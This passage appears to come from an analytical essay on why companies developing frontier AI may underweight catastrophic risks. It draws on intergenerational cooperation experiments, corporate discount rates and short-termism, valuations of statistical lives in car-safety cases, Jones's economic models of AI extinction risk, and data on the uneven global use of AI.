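The spokespeople seem to have changed other members' minds. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the students who sat with a spokesperson favoured B, compared with 28% of those in ordinary groups. But 10 of the 33 spokespeople whose final opinions were clear favoured A, so a proxy who shares in the profits may stop speaking for the people she represents.

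Some of the effect may have come from better discussion rather than representation. Groups with a spokesperson talked for almost six minutes on average, compared with three and a half for the others. Timilsina and colleagues analysed recordings of the same discussions and found that groups also did better when somebody opened from a neutral standpoint, which brought out a wider range of ideas. If that is right, a good chair could provide some of the same benefit as a spokesperson.

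The evidence is weaker than 60 groups would suggest, because the groups formed only 12 chains of five and their decisions were not independent. Each group could see on a whiteboard what its predecessors had chosen. The difference still appears between whole chains. All seven chains with spokespeople chose B at least twice, while three of the five without them did so once or never. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what the professors running the session seemed to want.

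### Why the spokesperson failed in Dhaka

Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran the game in Bangladesh with 504 people, half in the capital, Dhaka, and half in farming villages in the northern district of Bogra. The table compares their results with those from Japan.

| Place | Groups choosing B with a spokesperson | Groups choosing B without one |
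|---|---|---|
| Japanese university | 21 of 35 (60%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Dhaka | 13 of 42 (31%) | 12 of 42 (29%) |
| Villages in Bogra | 36 of 42 (86%) | 31 of 42 (74%) |

The spokesperson made almost no difference in Dhaka. In the villages, most groups chose B even without one, which left less room for improvement. The effect across both places was not statistically significant.

Shahrier and colleagues attribute the low figures in Dhaka to capitalism, which they think makes people more competitive. If they are right, competition may also make frontier AI companies less willing to sacrifice for later generations. But Dhaka and the villages differ in many ways, and the researchers concede that they did not establish which differences mattered.

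Other measurements suggest a narrower explanation, that a spokesperson may need someone in the group who is open to persuasion, although neither experiment was designed to test this. The researchers asked each participant to choose between several ways of dividing points with a stranger, and classed people who consistently picked the generous, equal split as "prosocial". In Dhaka, 53 of the 84 groups had no prosocial member, whereas in Japan every group with a spokesperson had at least one.

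Later accounts of this work are more positive than its figures. In *Introducing the Unheard*, one of the game's developers describes the spokesperson as "very effective" in Japan, Bangladesh and Nepal. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the effect was significant in rural Bangladesh, but the 2016 working paper describes only a slight increase there.

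In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had every participant speak for the next generation instead of using a separate spokesperson. Participants first made a request of the present generation as members of the next one, then decided as members of the present one. Kuo and colleagues report that this made people 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

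Kuo and colleagues surveyed about 950 people in Taiwan and asked half of them to imagine future generations. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing scheme, which has no such tax, by 11%, though the choice was hypothetical. The researchers also cite a study in which imagining future people did not make participants more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

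It is also unclear how long these effects last. Ghinna and Kotani (2025), in *Future generations and intergenerational sustainability towards SDGs*, reviewed 119 papers and found that few tested whether changes in behaviour persisted. In a company, the effect would have to withstand profitable temptations for years, rather than the ten minutes the Japanese students had to hold out. More tests by people with no stake in the idea would also help, because the field's most prolific authors were Tatsuyoshi Saijo, who proposed the imaginary spokesperson, and Kotani, with 23 and 18 of the 119 papers.

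### Which successors people favour

People are more generous to future generations if they might benefit themselves. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of passing the resource on to themselves. These players showed more restraint, except when the researchers played sounds of people chatting. They suspect that the chatter made players imagine a large crowd, in which they and their descendants would be less likely to benefit.

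An AI executive's selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe is a stake of this kind, and it does not cover people who will be born much further in the future than she looks ahead for her family.

How much people sacrifice also depends on whom they picture as their successors. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) reports two preregistered studies, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants. People made more sustainable choices when the benefits would go to future members of their own group, and more selfish ones when outsiders would benefit. The second study defined the groups by nationality, Japanese and Chinese. This suggests that a manager who thinks of future people as her compatriots' grandchildren may do less for grandchildren on another continent.

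Negotiation among living people doesn't solve the problem, because the easiest agreement may be one that harms people who are absent. *Study suggests present generation's negotiators ignore consequences for future generations* (Reinke, 2023) describes research at two German universities in which negotiators put their own interests ahead of future generations'. A company's investors, staff and customers could similarly agree to release an AI system early, which would benefit all of them but pass the danger to people who had no part in the agreement.

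### How far the games are from a company's decision

The sums at stake were tiny. In the pool game, players earned 50 cents for turning up and at most another dollar, so restraint cost them about 50 cents. In Japan, choosing B cost each student 300 yen on average, or roughly $2.50. Hauser and colleagues point out that online players behave much like laboratory players who stand to win about ten times as much. That supports the online method, but it is little evidence of how an executive would act if she stood to lose millions or her company's lead.

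The successors were also unusually close to the participants. The Japanese students could see theirs in the waiting room, and in *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* (2023), the next "generation" was four people who would take part about a week later. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (2024) looked further ahead by telling participants how many descendants they could expect over the next 250 years, although no experimenter can pay those descendants.

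A player who emptied the pool or chose option A made later players poorer but could not affect whether those players existed. The results are therefore more relevant to decisions that leave future people worse off than to decisions that risk extinction. Players also knew that the harm was certain and how large it would be, whereas a manager approving a release can more easily decide that an uncertain danger is too small to count.

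The players were online workers in the pool game, students in Japan, and people from many occupations in Bangladesh. None of them was choosing on behalf of a company with investors and rivals. Executives might be more or less generous than these people in their private lives, but an executive who releases a model early can also say that she owed it to her shareholders. A player who took 20 units had no such excuse, because she could only have taken them for herself.

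## Financial evidence on discount rates and short-termism

Players in these experiments weighed a gain today against a loss minutes or weeks away, but an executive may have to weigh a gain this year against a loss decades away. A standard method in finance is to discount the loss, which means counting later money as worth less than the same sum today. If her company uses a high discount rate, a disaster in 2080 can count for almost nothing in its calculations, even if someone has recorded the full cost.

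### How discounting works

The formula is short:

present value = loss ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the loss. At a rate of 2%, a loss of $1 billion in 100 years counts as about $138 million today. At 12%, it counts as about $12,000.

It makes sense to discount future money because a company that sets aside $138 million and earns 2% a year will have $1 billion in a century, enough to pay whoever suffers the loss. This works only if someone sets the money aside and leaves it alone for 100 years, and if money can repair the harm, as it can for a flooded warehouse but not for a death.

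### Being later and being richer

Governments discount too, for instance when they decide how much to spend on preventing floods or climate change. Economists often build the rate for such decisions from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who wrote about saving for later generations in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being counts for less only because it comes later. In the second term, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

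The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about these numbers in their work on climate change. Stern's 2006 review for the British government set δ at 0.1% and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3% a year, his discount rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 2 for η, which gives a rate of 5.5% with growth of about 2%. A $1 billion loss in 100 years counts as about $250 million today at Stern's rate and less than $5 million at Nordhaus's. This difference is a large part of why Stern wanted deep cuts in emissions at once and Nordhaus wanted to begin more gradually.

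Most of both rates comes from growth. That part discounts future losses of money because the people who bear them will probably be richer, and losing $100 matters less to a banker than to a cleaner. It does not discount losses simply because people are born later, and it becomes negative if they are poorer. Someone born in 2080 into a world of engineered infections and long quarantines may well be poorer than her grandparents. If consumption fell by 1% a year, Stern's other numbers would give a rate of −0.9%, and a loss in 100 years would count for about two and a half times as much as the same loss today.

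Pure time preference discounts people for living later. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, a death in 100 years counts for less than a quarter of a death today, even if the two people are the same age and enjoy life equally. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit objected that at 5% a single death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He saw no more reason to discount harm for each year between us and the victim than for each mile. Later effects are often less certain, but then a manager should discount for the uncertainty, which doesn't grow at a fixed rate each year.

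Nordhaus thought a discount rate should match the returns that people and markets actually require. He also showed how large a sacrifice a rate near zero could require. Suppose scientists discovered a flaw in the climate that would cost the world 0.1% of its consumption every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, people today should give up as much as 56% of a year's consumption to remove it. Few people would accept that. Parfit's answer to this kind of argument was that if there is a limit to what one generation must sacrifice, we should state it openly. If we instead shrink later people's losses until the sacrifice looks unnecessary, we misstate why we refuse it.

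### The rates companies use

A company usually applies its discount rate as a hurdle rate, the lowest expected yearly return at which managers will approve a project. The standard textbook advice is to set this rate at the company's cost of capital, the return its lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere for a similar risk, but most firms appear to set it higher.

Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, wrote to the chief executives of Fortune 1,000 companies in autumn 1990 and received 228 usable replies. The average hurdle rate was 12.2% after inflation, compared with a long-run return of about 7% on shares and less than 2% on corporate bonds. The inflation adjustment is approximate because two-thirds of the firms gave rates that included inflation, from which the researchers subtracted an assumed 5%. They also warned that executives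 who worried about short-sightedness might have been more likely to reply.

Some managers may set a high hurdle rate because they expect their staff to exaggerate. Poterba and Summers show that this correction penalises slow projects. If a five-year project and a ten-year project are really worth the same, but staff overstate the income from both by 10% in every year and the manager raises the hurdle rate to compensate, the five-year project will look better.

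Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, used what managers told investors instead of a questionnaire. Their team read 74,000 paragraphs from company conference calls between 2002 and 2021. In 2014, for example, the software firm Intuit put its cost of capital at 9% to 9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%. Across the sample, discount rates averaged 15.7% and firms' estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4%. These figures presumably include inflation, so they don't show that hurdle rates have risen since 1990.

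Part of the gap arises because many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and raise the hurdle rate to make up for them. Among firms that clearly counted all those costs, the average rate was 11.5%. Managers have reasons to be accurate on these calls, since lawyers may quote them in court. But managers stated a discount rate on only about 1% of the calls, and their firms tended to be large.

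The table shows what a loss of $1 billion counts for today at four rates. The column for 54 years takes us to 2080.

| Yearly rate | Loss in 5 years | Loss in 54 years | Loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | $933 million | $472 million | $249 million |
| 2% | $906 million | $343 million | $138 million |
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | $765 million | $56 million | $4.7 million |
| 12% (typical of the 1990 survey) | $567 million | $2.2 million | $12,000 |

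Few companies would ever calculate effects as far ahead as 2080. For *Presidential Address*, Graham (2022) surveyed finance chiefs and found that companies base decisions on internal forecasts they consider reliable only two years ahead.

A more basic problem is that a company applies its hurdle rate to its own income and costs. Harm to a child born in 2080 appears among them only if the company expects to pay for it, through a court award, a fine or lost sales. Otherwise the company counts the harm as zero, and using a lower discount rate, such as Stern's 1.4%, would not change that.

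### Whether managers neglect their own company's future

Short-termism is the habit of giving up larger profits later for smaller ones now. A high hurdle rate doesn't prove it, because a firm may have better uses for its money. The most direct evidence comes from asking managers what they would do when a quarter goes badly.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20. About 78% said they would give up some of the firm's value to keep profits smooth. To reach a profit target, 80% said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if it meant a small loss in value.

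The researchers also asked executives about a project with a 16% return at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. On average, executives put the chance of taking the project at 80% if profits would then exactly match analysts' forecast, and at 59% if the company would then miss the forecast by ten cents a share. Executives at technology firms put the second figure at 51%.

One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Many executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors punish missed forecasts severely. If listed AI companies behave the same way, safety research is an obvious cut in a bad quarter, because it is discretionary spending and customers may not notice its absence.

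Only 10.4% of the executives whom Graham and colleagues approached took part, and the scenarios were hypothetical. By contrast, 81% of the chief executives in Poterba and Summers's 1990 survey said their firms had never turned down a profitable investment because the stock market might penalise it. Executives may find it easier to admit what they might do than what they have done, or pressure from investors may have grown between the two surveys.

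In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) compared investment by privately held firms, which face less pressure over quarterly profits, with investment by listed firms of similar size in the same industry. They had more than 400,000 yearly records of private American firms from 2001 to 2011, supplied by the firms' accountants. The private firms invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities.

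Listed and private firms might differ for other reasons, so Asker and colleagues ran two further tests. Firms that joined the stock market without raising new money became less responsive to investment opportunities after listing. The gap between listed and private firms was widest in industries where share prices react most to profit news, and it vanished where prices don't react at all. That pattern is hard to explain unless managers are watching the share price. But the matching compared small listed firms with large private ones, and the largest tenth of listed firms responded much more strongly to opportunities than the rest.

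By contrast, *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax records from a representative sample of American corporations and found that listed and private firms invested similar amounts in buildings and equipment. Relative to their assets, listed firms spent roughly 50% more on research and development, which is usually slow to pay off. An earlier version of the study, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), found that firms put a larger share of their investment into research after listing and cut research spending when they went private.

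Access to money may explain some of this. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard found that listed natural gas producers responded more strongly than private ones to new opportunities, especially expensive shale projects. When gas prices were high, the average listed firm raised new capital worth 15% of its assets. Training frontier AI models is also extremely expensive, so gas producers may be a better guide to AI companies than the average firm in Asker's sample.

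Two scholars doubt that short-termism does much damage to the economy as a whole. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 2017 that people had been complaining about it for nearly 40 years. If firms had been underinvesting in the long term all that time, their profits should have suffered by now, but American corporate profits were close to record highs. He added that venture capital funds should have earned very high returns from the long-term projects that listed firms neglected, but their recent returns had been unremarkable. Mark Roe of Harvard Law School argued in his 2022 book *Missing the Target* that American spending on research had held up well, and that the stock market gave its highest valuations to technology firms that invest heavily in it.

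Both sides can be right, because the small or moderate sacrifices that executives described in the 2005 survey may hardly show in national figures. Even if the economy as a whole is healthy, one of those sacrifices could do serious harm if it is a month of safety testing at a company developing dangerous AI.

### Patience for profit

AI companies seem willing to wait for profits. According to press reports in September 2026, OpenAI expected to burn about $280 billion in cash by 2030. Investors who fund that spending are prepared to wait years for a return. Poterba and Summers found limited evidence of how large firms justify such spending. The typical company had several hurdle rates, with an average gap of 11 percentage points between the highest and lowest. The few executives who explained the gap suggested that their companies applied the lower rates to strategic projects, such as entering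 a new market.

Waiting a long time for profit is different from caring about the people who will be alive when it arrives. Roe draws this distinction for pollution. A company that dumps waste in a river may plan far ahead and still have no financial reason to stop if the harm falls on other people. He would call that company selfish rather than short-sighted, and the remedy is to make it pay for the damage or forbid the dumping.

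Patience gives an AI company some reason for caution, because the more it values profits in 2040, the more it loses if a disaster closes it down in 2030. But it can't lose more than its own value. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could add $20 billion to its value by releasing a model this month, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model kills everyone within weeks. The expected loss to shareholders is about $1 billion, so the release looks profitable. That calculation leaves out the expected eight million deaths, including those of shareholders. A lower discount rate wouldn't change the result, because the gain and the danger both arrive almost immediately.

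Patience can also increase AI risk. Distant profits are worth more to a patient company, so it has more reason to spend heavily now to reach them before a rival, while an impatient company might not build the model at all.

### What discounting does to an extinction

Many people who worry about AI expect the danger within years, and discounting has little effect over so short a period. At Nordhaus's 1.5% rate of pure time preference, eight billion deaths in five years count as about 7.4 billion deaths today. Even at a corporate rate of 12%, they count as about 4.5 billion. A company's discount rate therefore does not explain why it would give only token weight to the farmer who never uses AI.

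Discounting removes the people who would have lived after a catastrophe. Suppose that, without the catastrophe, eight billion people would be alive in every future year. At a constant discount rate r, all those years count for only 1/r years, however long humanity would have lasted. At 1.5%, that is about 67 years, shorter than many people's lives, and 77% of it falls within the next century. At 0.1%, the future counts for 1,000 years, and only about 10% of that falls within the next century. So a manager using the higher rate would mostly be protecting people alive today and their children, while one using the lower rate would mostly be protecting people who live more than a century from now, and could justify a much longer delay.

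Stern thought later people's well-being should count equally, and included a discount rate of 0.1% a year only for the chance that humanity would die out anyway, which comes to almost 10% over a century. A planner assessing a flood defence or a carbon tax can treat that chance as fixed, but a frontier AI company may be changing it, which makes the rate awkward to use here. If the company's models permanently raised the yearly chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.2%, humanity's expected future would fall from 1,000 years to 500.

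## Company records and jury studies on pricing lives

Before a company can discount a future death, it has to decide how much weight to give a death. Governments routinely put a figure on this. American carmakers did so in the 1970s, and juries later punished some of them heavily for it.

### What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Economists mostly estimate it from wages, by comparing the pay of similar workers in safer and more dangerous jobs. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives the example of a job that carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays an extra $910 a year for that risk. Among 10,000 such workers, an average of one will die each year, and together they receive $9.1 million in extra pay, so the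 value of a statistical life is $9.1 million.

That was the official American figure for transport policy in 2012. Prices and incomes have risen since, and the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for 2025. The department uses the figure to decide whether a safety rule, such as one requiring stronger car roofs, is worth its cost. When courts compensate a family for a death, by contrast, they mainly replace lost income, which Viscusi puts at about a tenth of the value of a statistical life.

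The dollar value placed on a life rises with income, because poorer people have less money to spend on safety and need it more urgently for other things. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has built this into his models of AI risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values a year of life for an average American at about six times what that person consumes in a year, or roughly $240,000. In one version of his formula, a year of life for someone who consumes half as much is worth about $50,000.

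If a company valued lives separately for each country, it would count a poor farmer's death as a small fraction of an American's in the same global catastrophe. Using the American figure for everyone avoids this, but it greatly overstates what most people could pay for safety. The single figure is still easier to defend when the risk is global, because the farmer's low figure reflects how little he could spend on protecting himself, and he is not creating the danger.

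### What the Pinto memo said

In 1973 two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, compared the cost of preventing certain car fires with the harm the fires caused.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from burns | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All harm prevented | | | $49.6 million |
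| Safer fuel systems | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The memo became notorious because of the Pinto, a cheap Ford with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972 another car hit a Pinto from behind on a California freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was badly hurt. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish and deter. The court later cut this to $3.5 million.

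In 1991, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the popular story that Ford worked out it was cheaper to let Pinto owners burn than to spend $11 a car. According to a summary on Overlawyered, a blog about American litigation, he found that Ford's memo covered fires after rollovers in American cars generally, not rear-end collisions in the Pinto. Ford prepared it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was considering a stricter rule and had calculated its own value for a death the year before.

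The memo's figure of $200,000 per death was still too low. Viscusi traces it to typical court awards, which measure a family's lost income rather than what people would pay to stay alive. By the memo's other numbers, the safer fuel systems were worth buying if preventing a death was worth more than about $690,000. A typical estimate of the value of a statistical life in 2000 was $7 million, or roughly $1.8 million in 1973 prices. Schwartz's correction clears Ford of the popular charge, but the memo was probably wrong to conclude that the safer systems weren't worth buying.

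In a similar General Motors (GM) document from 1973, an engineer named Edward Ivey also valued a death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively". Lawyers later argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank to a safer position for $8.59 a car. Viscusi calculates that, at $7 million a death, preventing the fires was worth $77 a car. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against GM in the case of six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu.

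### The ignition switch

By 2007 GM knew that the ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip from "run" to "off", which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating. It estimated that a recall would cost $100 million and did not begin one until 2014. GM attributed 13 deaths to the fault, but by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation scheme had accepted 50 death claims.

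At $9.1 million each, 13 deaths come to $118 million and 50 deaths to $455 million, so the recall was worth its estimated cost at either death toll. Viscusi acknowledges that this calculation relies on hindsight, but he found no sign that GM had compared the cost with the lives at stake, even in the 315-page report it commissioned on the failure. A company memo told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and even "safety". Managers also gave problems only token weight through what they called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done and nobody intended to do it.

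Viscusi suspects that carmakers stopped analysing risks because juries had punished them for it. He concedes that nobody has established this for GM, and a company can neglect safety for other reasons.

### Punished for having done the sums

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how jurors react to such documents. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car with a dangerous electrical design. The company had rejected a safer design that would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life saved. Courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment, reported by Viscusi (2002) in *Punitive Damages*.

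| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a death at $800,000, as the courts had | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a death at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an account of how similar studies had made cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

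A company that followed the regulator's own method would have rejected the safer design, because it cost $4 million per life saved, more than the official value of $3 million. The mock jurors still penalised that company ten times as heavily as the one that had done no analysis. Viscusi suggests that they treated the company's own figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. Even the most favourable account only brought the median award back down to $1 million.

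In a published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun found the result unsurprising after the uproar over the Pinto. The participants also read a short description on their own, while real jurors hear both sides and argue with each other. Judges can reduce an excessive award, as one did with Grimshaw's. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that a sample of state judges made fewer mistakes about risk than the jurors did.

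The jurors may not have been irrational, either. Many people think it is worse to sell a product knowing how many people it will kill than to sell it without having estimated the deaths. But punishing companies on that basis gives them a reason not to make such estimates, or at least not to record them.

AI companies have the same incentive not to estimate risks. Suppose a company estimated that releasing a model had a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic, released it anyway, and an epidemic then killed several thousand people. The victims' lawyers would show the jury that estimate. A rival that had never made one would have no such document to explain.

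Viscusi proposes barring victims' lawyers from introducing a company's safety analysis at trial if it uses the government's methods and its value of a statistical life. The company would lose this protection if the analysis favoured a safety measure that the company refused to adopt. The idea is easier to apply to cars than to AI, because crash records show how often fuel tanks catch fire, while there is no agreed method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

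### The price of a risk to everyone

If a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, or about $114 billion at $14.2 million per death. At a 1% chance, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, or more than $1,100 trillion, which is roughly ten times the world's annual output. If the average value placed on a life worldwide were a tenth of the American figure, a 1% chance would still cost about a year of world output.

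The smaller of these sums makes some sense, because it amounts to $14.20 per person for a one-in-a-million risk, and people do trade money against risks of that size. But it leaves out that the deaths would all happen together. An industry certain to kill 8,000 people in separate accidents would get the same price as a release that had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and would otherwise kill no one. Someone who cares whether humanity survives would not treat the two as equal.

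The larger sum is much less meaningful. A worker who accepts $910 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would not accept $9.1 million to be killed, because money is little use to the dead. The compensation people demand therefore rises faster than the risk, while the amount they can pay to avoid it is limited to what they have or can borrow. In theory, the two amounts are close enough for small risks that economists can use one figure for both, but they diverge for large risks.

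The wage figures also come from people who chose dangerous jobs, and people who mind danger least are the most likely to take such jobs. An imposed risk falls on everyone, including people who would never have accepted it. Viscusi describes a survey in which shoppers would pay $1.04 extra for an insecticide that cut the risk of poisoning by 5 in 10,000. When researchers offered them a version that raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it, and the rest wanted an average discount of $2.86. Viscusi doubts that policy should follow such reactions if they come from misjudging the risk. Even so, a figure based on volunteers is a doubtful guide to what the farmer would demand for a danger he never chose.

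### Charles Jones's models

Jones asks how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for being richer, if they valued their lives as much as the usual figures imply. This lets him avoid putting a price on extinction.

In his 2023 paper, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of extinction for each year of use. Society chooses how long to use it, and should stop once a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth as much as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With a 1% risk, that ratio is 10. A year of life starts out worth 6 years of consumption and gains value as people get richer, so society should use the AI for a while and then stop. With a 2% risk, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so society should never start.

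How long to continue at 1% depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which is η in Ramsey's discounting formula.

| η | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The first row looks reckless, and it depends on the assumption that each doubling of income adds as much well-being as the last. When η is 2, well-being has an upper limit. On Jones's numbers, an average American today is already at six-sevenths of that limit, so even infinite wealth would not justify a risk of extinction above one in seven. But he finds that people might reasonably accept much larger risks if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, because they would be risking their lives for a chance to live longer.

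In the simple version of the model, the number of future people makes no difference to the answer. Extinction would deprive later generations of their lives, but if humanity survived, they would all enjoy the higher consumption, so adding more of them increases the potential loss and the potential gain equally. This depends on the growth lasting forever. If a short delay would make AI safer and only postpone the same wealth by a few years, later generations would lose almost nothing and have much more reason to want the delay.

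Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up". He also assumes that the growth reaches everyone, and notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble their lives for it. Their willingness doesn't justify exposing the farmer to the risk if the wealth goes to somebody else.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will develop AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. How much to spend also depends on what the spending achieves. His main case makes these assumptions:

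- The chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount falls to 8.3%. When Jones drew the assumptions at random from wide ranges, the best amount averaged more than 8%, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in most cases. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which posed a risk of death of about 0.3%. But if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero.

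Future people matter more in this model because safety spending protects them and costs them nothing. According to *preventing the terminator scenario*, a post on the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, Jones's figure rises to 29.5% when the lives of children and grandchildren count. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models AI takeovers, also finds that a well-meaning planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and calls current spending on AI safety alarmingly low. Because the two studies use much the same reasoning, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent approaches would be. The least certain number in Jones's model is how much the spending would reduce the risk, which wage surveys can't measure. His case for substantial spending doesn't depend on counting future people, though, and it holds over a wide range of guesses.

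### A company cannot lose more than it owns

The planner in these models counts every life lost, while a company considers only its own costs, which limited liability caps. The company can pay victims only until its assets run out, and its shareholders can lose the money they invested but usually not their houses or savings.

If the $1 trillion company that could gain $20 billion from a release had to pay $14.2 million for every death it caused, about 70,000 deaths would bankrupt it. Any deaths beyond that would add nothing to its bill. At that price, the deaths of everyone alive would come to about $114,000 trillion, so the company's own loss would be less than a thousandth of 1% of the total. Even if the company prices each life accurately, its financial calculation leaves out the rest.

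This greatly affects which risks look acceptable. If the company counts only its own money, it gains from the release as long as the chance of extinction is below 2%. If it counted everyone's lives at the American figure, the chance would have to be below about one in six million. Including customers' gains, even if they were a hundred times the company's, would raise that limit only to about one in 57,000.

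Legal limits can keep what a company pays well below what it could afford. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the most the law allowed, for failing to report the ignition switch defect, although the 13 deaths came to $118 million at the government's own value per life. GM's 2009 bankruptcy may also have shielded it from some of the claims.

Viscusi wants penalties to equal the value of the lives lost, divided by the chance that the company gets caught. If GM had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, its penalty for 13 deaths under this rule would have been about $1.18 billion. The rule works for a hidden defect but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the penalty.

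A government could instead charge for expected deaths before any harm occurs. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would then cost the company $114 billion on the day of release, and the farmer's life would have real weight in its decision. But somebody would have to estimate the chance. The company would probably know the most about it, and would have a financial incentive to keep the estimate low.

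## Data on who bears AI risk and who benefits

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill both daily users of AI and people who had never heard of it. AI's benefits are spread much less evenly. Several organisations publish figures on who uses AI, and some information is available about who owns it.

### Who uses AI

Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI (products that produce text, images or code) in the second quarter of 2026. That is about a billion people, more than the 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues reported, partly because Microsoft counts anyone who used a product at all during the period.

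The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate, at 73.3%. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has a rate of about 33%. Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026) places it just behind Hungary.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) warned of a widening gap between the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and the Global South. Microsoft (2026) found that the gap had grown in the first quarter of 2026, and it grew again in the second.

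| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

The gap looks more stable as a ratio, since the rate of use in the North has stayed at about 1.8 times the rate in the South. Because the South has far more people, the latest figures imply that about two-thirds of users live there.

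Anthropic's Economic Index compares use of its chatbot, Claude, with each country's working-age population. The September 2025 edition reported that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, while Nigeria used it a fifth as much as expected. It also found that 1% more income per person went with about 0.7% more use. On that pattern, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its use relative to population. Anthropic (2026) still considers income a good explanation of the differences, although at least one critic who examined the report thought its data did not support the claim.

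Around two billion people are not online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, puts internet use at 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. In the least developed countries, the median mobile data package costs 6.1% of average income, about five times the worldwide figure. Using AI requires electricity and computing as well as a connection, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lacked these basics.

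### What these figures leave out

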